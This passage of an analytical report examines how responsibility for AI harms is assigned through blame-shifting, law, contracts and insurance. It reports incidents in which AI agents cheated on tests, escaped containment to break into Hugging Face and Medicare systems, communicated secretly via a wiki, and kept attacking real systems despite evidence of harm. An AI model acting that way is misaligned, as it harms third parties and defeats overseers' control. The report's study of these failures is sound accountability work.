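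Because naviHealth belongs to the same group, UnitedHealth can't easily blame an outside supplier. Humana, a competitor that also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit and could more easily blame its supplier. But Humana could have compared the forecasts with its own patients' needs, so buying the tool from another company would not excuse a failure to check.

### Deloitte's partial refund

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited research that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report that October and agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee. The government said the findings and recommendations had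 not changed.

The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model through a Microsoft service licensed by the government department. Deloitte could therefore have tried to blame OpenAI, Microsoft or the department. But Deloitte had chosen how to use the model and put its name to the report, and it could have checked the references far more easily than anyone else. The original report had not mentioned the AI, so the department had no particular reason to check the references.

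Deloitte therefore bore some of the cost, but a partial refund is a weak deterrent if most such errors go unnoticed. If a firm loses a quarter of its fee when it is caught, and it is caught one time in five, it can expect to lose only 5% of its fee. A buyer can strengthen the deterrent by requiring consultants to disclose their use of AI before they start, checking a sample of references on delivery, and withholding the final payment until the sample passes.

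## Blame placed on the AI system

A company can also blame the AI system, which cannot defend itself or pay compensation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, rejected a version of this argument.

### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, as long as they applied within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused a refund.

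Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This phrase is his description of the argument, though people often quote it as the airline's own. He called the argument "remarkable" because the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

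Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped Air Canada either, since an employer is usually responsible for what its staff tell customers at work. If Air Canada's argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have had nobody to claim from.

The airline also blamed the user, arguing that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

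The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, giving no reason for its main argument and no information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared company might have shown that it had tested the chatbot carefully, but it would then have been defending its own conduct rather than claiming that the chatbot was independent. California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously.

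### Sentences with nobody in them

Companies can shift blame onto a machine without making a legal argument. If a bank writes that "the algorithm declined your loan", the customer cannot tell who chose the rule. Perhaps the bank's credit committee set the minimum score at 650 and the customer scored 640. The committee could lower the minimum or make an exception, but a customer who thinks the algorithm decided will not know to ask for either.

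A passive sentence can also leave out the machine. "An incorrect dose was sent" would accurately describe the clinic case but omit the vendor's decision to send each reply after twenty seconds.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Scientific American noted that the word "rogue" implies rebellion or malice, and quoted the academic Alan Woodward, who answered "No" to the idea that the agent had run amok. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the companies seemed to mean "it's not us to blame, it's the model". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argued in a column summarised by the university that describing the agents as if they were people shields the company's technical blunders from scrutiny.

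DW reported that OpenAI "said" its models had gone rogue, but the blog post OpenAI published that day, its first statement, does not contain the word. Journalists can therefore hide a company's decisions without the company asking them to. OpenAI did call the models "hyperfocused" on their test, which also directs attention to the models rather than the people running them.

Describing an AI agent in human terms can help explain why it attacked a system, but an account of the incident also has to explain who gave it the opportunity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), sees no value in avoiding "the language of intention" when behaviour is hard to understand without it. For example, an engineer who thinks of an agent as trying to pass a test can predict that it may look for the answers. The column objects that words such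 as "conspiring" make it easy to forget the company's failure.

### Agents in other people's systems

Three sets of incidents in 2026 show how companies divide the blame between a model and themselves. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during four sets of tests that were supposed to be simulations.

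| Incident | What the company attributed to the model | Problems in set-up and supervision | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Cheating, refusing to give up, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals | OpenAI did not apply its usual safeguards and monitoring, and early warnings did not reach the right leaders | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
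| OpenAI and Medicare | "Actions we did not intend" | The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach |
| Anthropic's tests | At first, a largely understandable mistake; later, biased reasoning and recklessness | The internet connection was open, and Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence | Anthropic found three cases on 24 July, began notifying those affected on 27 July and published on 30 July |

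OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the missing safeguards in its first statement, but it admitted much more on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and restarted the tests, and the attack followed within days. If OpenAI's current monitoring had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

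The two statements also give different impressions of who found the problem. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", though it also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. According to the August timeline, OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said at a conference that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure. The July sentence may be literally true, but it gives OpenAI more credit than the order of events supports.

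OpenAI was less open about another episode, in which its agents used a German wiki to communicate. According to Fortune (2026), it confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had found out. The researchers who uncovered the episode noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. They inferred that employees had probably shut the agents down, which is plausible but unproven.

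Later that month, OpenAI published the first six of its regular reports on such behaviour under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company deserves credit for disclosing this voluntarily. But the reports are about misaligned models, so readers should check whether each one also covers who set up the task, what supervision was in place and when staff learned of the problem.

### The Medicare delay

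In the Australian case, the agent's behaviour is especially easy to separate from the company's response. Documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) date the breach to 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency 29 days after that, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

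The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had "identified". It then disclosed that the model had used the flaw to read internal files, and offered evidence and a briefing. A reader who saw only the opening could have mistaken it for a routine report of a fault in the agency's software. The agency first looked at the email about 36 hours later. The government then caused further delay, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

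OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, accused the company of taking "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI deserves credit for finding an intrusion that Australian agencies had missed, and it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the agent's behaviour does not explain the 29-day delay, because OpenAI's staff already knew about the breach and could have reported it.

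### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but "a misunderstanding" with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic listed checks that both companies could have made, and wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular later said that it had resolved the issues and was developing new testing standards.

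A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described some of the human choices behind the incidents. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. By spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Staff had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so models kept training on tasks that rewarded cheating. Anthropic suspects this contributed to the incidents.

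On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July diagnosis, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. To test those beliefs, researchers reran parts of the most serious case, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5, with clearer evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

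This revision blamed the model more but was more candid. Anthropic sells its models, so a badly configured test is less damaging to its business than a reckless product. Amazon's "user error" explanation for its outage protected its coding agent in the same way. Blaming the AI is therefore not always evasive. A reviewer should ask which explanation would harm the company least, and give more weight to admissions that harm it.

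### Why a misaligned model does not clear its developer

Misalignment can be a correct explanation for a harm, but it leaves open how the model came to act against people's intentions and why it was in a position to hurt anyone.

Both developers had trained the models themselves and knew about milder versions of the behaviour. Anthropic had described biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards. OpenAI had long known that models cheat on tests, and its investigation found that complex cheating had become more common during one training run, which then reinforced it. Both could therefore have expected this kind of behaviour.

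The developers also chose the conditions in which the models ran. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls can reduce its tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The choice of tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents also had no safe way to give up.

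Containment matters more when a test requires switching off some protections. A laboratory that studies how infectious a germ is cannot excuse the germ's escape by saying it turned out to be very infectious.

OpenAI has a partial defence, because it had tested its containment and the models got through it using previously unknown flaws. This reduces the blame for the first escape, but less so for the July attack, since staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. Anthropic does not have this defence, because the connection was open. It accepts that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, though it adds that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail.

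A developer that tests its own model is responsible for both the model and the test, so blaming the model instead of the test still leaves the developer at fault. But a hospital or bank that buys an agent can fairly blame the developer for hiding a known flaw.

### Experiments on blame and honesty

Delegating to a machine can make it easier to do wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people were paid more for reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75% were honest. When they only set the machine a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

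People who set a goal could profit from cheating without asking for a lie. So could a manager who tells an AI agent to "maximise sales" and does not ask how it does so. An auditor should therefore read the goals that managers set as well as any explicit instructions.

In other studies, participants wrote instructions for either a person or a language model. They did not always ask models to cheat more than people, which suggests that the vagueness of an instruction may matter more than whether a machine receives it. But the models carried out fully dishonest instructions about 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the task and model, compared with about 25% to 40% for people. Specific instructions not to cheat reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

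Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied how outsiders assign blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, they asked people about imaginary crashes in which a pedestrian died. Two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control of the car. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have, which fits the moral crumple zone.

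*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson, Arnestad and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies in which participants read about hiring that discriminated by gender. They were less outraged when an algorithm made the decisions than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. This was mainly because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. They also praised companies less when an algorithm reduced inequality.

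Even a small effect of this kind could change what a company does. Suppose a biased hiring system exposes a firm to a $10 million claim, and a jury would find against it 60% of the time if managers had made the decisions but 50% of the time if an algorithm had. The firm's expected payment falls from $6 million to $5 million, so a $5.5 million fix would no longer save it money.

*Blame attribution asymmetry in human-automation cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) reports four experiments with 1,045 people. Participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human driver did. They also blamed the automation and its creators more, and thought the victim deserved more compensation.

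Researchers also disagree about the effect of making a machine seem human. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers were more forgiving of a brand after an algorithm's error than after a person's, but less so if the algorithm had human features. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and, in one experiment, blamed the company less. Calling an agent "rogue" could therefore help or hurt a company.

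Together, these experiments support the claim that delegating to a machine can make people less honest and sometimes reduces the blame on people or companies. They do not support a general rule that machines attract less blame. Most of the studies of blame used short, imaginary cases, and none of the experiments tested whether executives adopt AI to escape responsibility.

### A rewriting test

Readers of a company's account of an incident can check for missing decisions by rewriting it. Where the subject of a sentence is a model or a process, or the sentence doesn't say who acted, they can name the person or team whose decision made the event possible. If the account doesn't identify that person or team, readers can ask who made the decision.

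OpenAI's August account opens with models that "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". Much of what lay behind this can be rewritten from the rest of the account:

- OpenAI staff ran the models with reduced safeguards and without monitoring their reasoning.
- An internal team saw warning signs in late May.
- The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand those signs.
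- Somebody approved restarting the tests.

The last sentence contains no name or job title, and the others do not explain why the warning went no further. The same exercise works on shorter statements.

| The company's wording | The decision to look for | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" (OpenAI, July) | Running the test without them | Who approved this, and did anyone suggest keeping the monitoring on? |
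| "Our models took actions we did not intend" (OpenAI on Medicare) | Letting an agent with fewer safeguards use live government websites | Who allowed it, and who decided when and how to tell the agency? |
| "A misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" (Anthropic) | Starting the tests without checking the connection | Which company had the duty to check, and what did each think the other had done? |
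| The chatbot used "misleading words" (Air Canada) | Putting the chatbot online | Who compared its answers with the fare rules? |

Some sentences should keep the model as their subject. "Claude continued the attack" is the clearest way to describe what happened, and replacing Claude with an engineer would make the sentence false. But the account as a whole should also name the decisions that allowed the attack. Sometimes nobody had the job of checking, and then the account should examine how managers divided the work.

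Naming people can discourage staff from reporting mistakes, which is why engineers use blameless post-mortems, reviews that look for causes without punishing individuals. Anthropic followed this practice. A public account can protect staff by giving job titles instead of names, while the board or a regulator sees the full version. Job titles also make it easier to notice if the rewritten account mentions only junior staff. "An engineer left the connection open" and "the head of testing let the tests begin without an independent check" both describe human decisions, but the head of testing had more power to prevent the harm.

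## Assigning liability by law, contract and insurance

Even when the people whose decisions caused a harm are known, law, contracts and insurance determine who pays for it. A company that can predict the outcome will adjust its testing to how much it expects to pay. In the two-firm race described earlier, testing became profitable only once each firm expected to pay for about half of the harm it caused. Legislators can raise or lower the share a firm expects to pay through four choices.

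| Choice | Effect on testing | Effect on shifted blame |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or strict liability | Under a fault rule, a firm has reason to run the tests a court would expect. Under strict liability it also pays for what those tests miss, so it has reason to look for better ones | Under a fault rule, a careful firm can leave the loss with the injured person |
| Who must prove causation | If the injured person must, a firm gains from keeping few records. If the firm must disprove it, good logs become valuable | A heavy burden on the injured person lets each firm point to another firm's part of the system |
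| Whether each party owes the whole sum | A firm that may have to cover a bankrupt partner's share has reason to check the partner's work | The firms argue among themselves after the injured person has the money |
| Whether following a standard is a defence | A full defence removes the reason to test for anything the standard omits | A firm can blame whoever wrote the standard |

### How the choices work together

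Suppose the clinic assistant would cause $6 million of harm if the vendor released it untested, but only $1 million if the vendor first spent $2 million on tests. If courts never made mistakes, either a fault rule or strict liability would lead the vendor to test. Under a fault rule, a vendor that tested would pay only the $2 million for tests, because it had taken care and would owe no damages. A vendor that didn't test would pay $6 million in damages. Under strict liability, the vendor would pay for any harm, so it would pay $3 million if it tested and $6 million if it didn't.

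But the vendor usually holds the evidence of what it did. If patients could prove only 30% of the time that it had wrongly skipped the tests, skipping them would cost it $1.8 million, which is less than the tests cost. Under strict liability, patients don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the assistant caused the injury. If they could do so only 30% of the time, the vendor would pay a total of $2.3 million with the tests and $1.8 million without them, so it would still skip them. The burden of proof can therefore matter more than the choice between fault and strict liability.

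Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether a fault rule is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk from AI agents. Under such a rule, people injured by a careful company's agent bear the loss themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, as the law does for other unusually dangerous activities. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it followed industry practice. But strict liability makes a company pay for accidents no test could have prevented and gives it no credit for the people its product helps, so the company may hold back a useful product.

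The third choice matters most when a liable party cannot pay. Suppose a child's injury costs $5 million, and a court puts 60% of the fault on the vendor, 30% on the model's developer and 10% on the clinic. The vendor is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the child receives $2 million. Under joint and several liability, each party owes the whole amount, so the child can collect all $5 million from the developer. This rule gives large developers a reason not to sell to reckless vendors, but it also lets the child collect everything from the clinic, which could bankrupt it.

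If complying with a standard is a full defence, firms have certainty about their liability, and this may persuade careless ones to comply. But it also removes their legal incentive to test beyond the standard. If a standard for medical chatbots covered only adult doses, a vendor could stop testing children's doses at no legal risk. A middle course is to treat breaking the standard as proof of a defect and following it as some evidence in the firm's favour.

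### What American courts can do now

US courts have settled little about who is liable when AI causes harm. University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define how careful a company must be, or whether the developer or the deployer is liable. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that one court let a product liability claim over a chatbot go ahead in *Garcia v. Character.AI*. Elsewhere, it is still unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product.

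AI agents make liability harder to assign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. It is hard to prove that anyone intended a break-in that an agent chose for itself. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that current law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for.

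One proposal is to treat an AI agent like an employee, whose employer is liable for wrongs done at work. But *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that an employer is liable on this basis only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to break.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing law can cope better than this suggests. He disputes the claim that AI's unpredictability breaks the causal link a claimant has to prove. Ordinary negligence law partly supports him, since a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm without having foreseen its details.

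### California bars one excuse

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026. A California Legislature analysis gives the example of makers who might claim that they are not responsible for their system's misdiagnosis of a patient because it acted independently. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, the technology lobby TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while labour unions supported it.

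The law firm Baker Botts observes that the ban is narrow. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still contest causation or foreseeability, offer any other defence, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The clinic assistant's vendor could not argue that the assistant chose the adult dose on its own, but it could argue that the dose did not cause the child's illness, that nobody could have foreseen this kind of error, or that the clinic failed to check.

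Courts will have trouble distinguishing the foreseeability argument, "we could not have known the system would do this", from "the system did this by itself", though the company's test records can help. AB 316 stops a company from blaming the machine, but the company can still blame a person, such as a nurse. The law creates no new right to sue, so the claimant must still prove negligence or a defect.

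### The EU's new rules for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, goes much further by imposing strict liability for defective products, expressly including software. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and earlier ones stay under the 1985 rules. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the start date from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The original wording would have left products launched on 9 December under neither set of rules.

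A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to go on learning. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets considerable help:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes a defect.
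- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company may rebut each presumption. If these rules raised patients' chance of success in the earlier example from 30% to 70%, skipping the tests would cost the vendor $4.2 million and running them would cost $2.7 million, so it would run them.

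Blame is also harder to pass on. The vendor cannot reduce what it owes the child by pointing to the clinic's failure to check, and no contract can limit the child's claim. If the fault came from the underlying model, its developer is also liable as the maker of a defective component. The child can then claim the whole sum from either company. But the ban on contractual limits protects only injured people. A vendor that has paid can seek repayment from the developer under national law, but a liability cap in their contract may leave the vendor with most of the bill.

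A company can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while it controlled the product. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so failing to look is no defence. Member states may remove this defence for some products. A company is also not liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but this is much narrower than a general defence for following standards.

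The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not compensate businesses, or people who lose a job or a loan because of a biased system. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

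### Duties along the supply chain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties before any harm occurs. Developers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them documentation of what the models can and cannot do. Stricter rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or emergency patients. The provider must test such a system, state its accuracy in the instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs.

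The deployer must follow the instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A hospital that gave its triage nurse 20 seconds per patient would have difficulty showing that it had supported her.

A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then help with information and access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. This exception is reasonable if the provider enforces its ban. Otherwise, the provider can avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, while still selling to companies that ignore it.

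The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but a breach of one of its mandatory safety rules can trigger the presumption of a defect under the product directive. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would weaken this link by postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a third law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered some of the people the product directive leaves out. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect an agreement.

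Losing the proposal mainly affects people with claims against deployers and people whose harm is financial. The triage patient could have used it in a claim against the hospital, whose staffing decision is not a product defect. She must now rely on national negligence law, which differs across the EU's 27 countries. Victims of discrimination lose less because EU equality law already eases their burden of proof.

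### American proposals to expand liability

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken "all possible care". A product that broke a safety regulation would count as defective, and a product could still be found defective if it complied.

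Unlike the EU directive, the bill would also void terms in business contracts that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to its customers. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would have to pay in its place. Otherwise, a deployer would be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The hospital did neither, since it used the triage tool as the vendor intended, so the patient would need to sue the hospital under state law, which the bill would mostly leave in force.

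In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors argue that companies have put releasing products quickly ahead of designing them safely. Liability has an advantage over detailed regulation here because the company usually knows better than any official which tests would find the worst faults. The Future of Life Institute adds that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. On this argument, holding developers liable relieves small businesses of that liability.

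Opponents are also concerned about small businesses. If defending one lawsuit costs $1 million, that is half a year's revenue for a start-up earning $2 million and 0.01% for a company earning $10 billion. The AI LEAD Act defines AI systems broadly enough to cover much ordinary software, so many defendants would be small. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg questions the bill's fairness because it would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. Such retroactive liability can compensate people, but it comes too late to make companies test those products before release.

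The incidents of 2026 led to narrower proposals. In October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with both criminal and civil penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The same month, Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would not allow reasonable care as a defence (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

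### Shields and a single national rule

Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers who publish technical details of their models from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. The bill would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, according to NBC News. Her office argued that outdated rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when a trained professional is using the tool.

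Holding the professional liable is fair when they have the information and time to check the AI's output. Schwartz had both when ChatGPT gave him invented cases, but the triage nurse did not have both. A better liability shield would require both disclosure and evidence that real users catch the errors.

Liability shields may also encourage companies to disclose problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls immunity a "carrot" that a government can offer in return for outside audits and disclosure. Under ordinary liability, a record of a dangerous test result can become evidence against the company, which gives it a reason not to run the test or record the result. Offering immunity in exchange for disclosure works only if someone checks the disclosures and companies that hide information lose their immunity.

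The White House has leaned both towards and against holding AI developers liable. According to The Fulcrum, its legislative framework from earlier in 2026 recommended that developers not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. In September Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. The positions are compatible if courts can separate misuse from bad design, but in cases such as Grok's sexualised images, a company can describe a foreseeable use of its product as misuse.

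Several federal drafts would also override state law. The Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The sponsors wanted greater uniformity, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

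A Senate draft from September would override state AI rules, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes a looser approach in March's draft Trump America AI Act, which would override some state rules but allow stronger ones.

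One national rule would help small firms most, since they can least afford to comply with fifty state rules. But a strict federal rule would be just as uniform as a weak one. If Congress removed state liability without replacing it, companies would gain certainty by no longer paying for some of the harm they caused.

None of these proposals had become law by the November 2026 elections, and any bill still pending lapses when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats, who will control both chambers, are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

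### Harm that lawsuits do not reach

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, so liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Weil (2024) has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they can still afford to. Courts would have to estimate how close each accident came to catastrophe, which they have little experience of doing.

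Making someone else pay for harm caused by an insolvent company helps the injured but has drawbacks. The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money. Under the AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule, deployers would have to pay for insolvent developers, which would give them a reason to avoid financially weak ones. But a clinic that had to pay for a fault it could not have found could seek repayment only from the insolvent developer.

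Other harms are large in total but too small for any one person to sue over, such as a billing system overcharging a million people by $20 each. Class actions and lawsuits by public officials can help, and the AI LEAD Act would allow both. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, which is difficult when each person sees only one decision.

Courts are also slow compared with AI development. The Florida jury reached its verdict against Tesla more than six years after the crash, and the appeal continued into 2026. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, $5 million payable in six years is equivalent to about $2.8 million today. The managers who skipped the tests may have left by then, and the product will probably have changed many times.

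### What insurance can add

An insurer can respond faster, by charging a careless company more before anyone is hurt. Suppose the clinic assistant's vendor must pay for all harm. If an insurer cannot tell whether the vendor has run its tests, it might charge $6 million either way, and the vendor would have no reason to spend $2 million on testing. An insurer that inspects the test records could charge $6 million without the tests and $1 million with them, so the vendor would run the tests. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the price or the terms depend on what the company does. A flat premium reduces safety, because the insurer then pays for the harm caused by the vendor's haste.

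The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related claims. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A company that relies on its general liability policy may therefore have no cover for harm caused by its chatbot.

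Insurers worry partly that many AI claims could arrive together. If 1,000 clinics each have an independent 1% yearly risk of a $1 million claim, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and plan for them. If all the clinics use the same AI model and one fault affects them all, the insurer may see no claims for decades and then $1 billion in a single year. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on.

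An insurance exclusion can give a wealthy company more reason to prevent harm, because the company has to bear the loss itself. But if a small vendor loses its cover, an injured patient may collect nothing. Legislators could require vendors in dangerous fields to carry insurance, as many countries do for drivers, but vendors could not comply if no insurer would sell it. The EU directive gives the Commission until December 2030 to report on the availability of product liability insurance, which is late for a market that is already changing.

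US nuclear law offers a partial model for handling the largest AI risks. It requires each nuclear operator to buy private insurance and all operators to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. This gives competitors a financial reason to care about one another's safety. However, the law also limits the industry's total liability, so the public may bear losses beyond that limit.

### A contract checklist

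The parties to an AI contract can place many risks sensibly without waiting for legislators. Before signing, they should check seven points.

1. **One owner for each risk.** List the likely harms and name the party that can reduce each one most cheaply. The vendor takes faults in the product, and the deployer takes its own settings, data and staffing.
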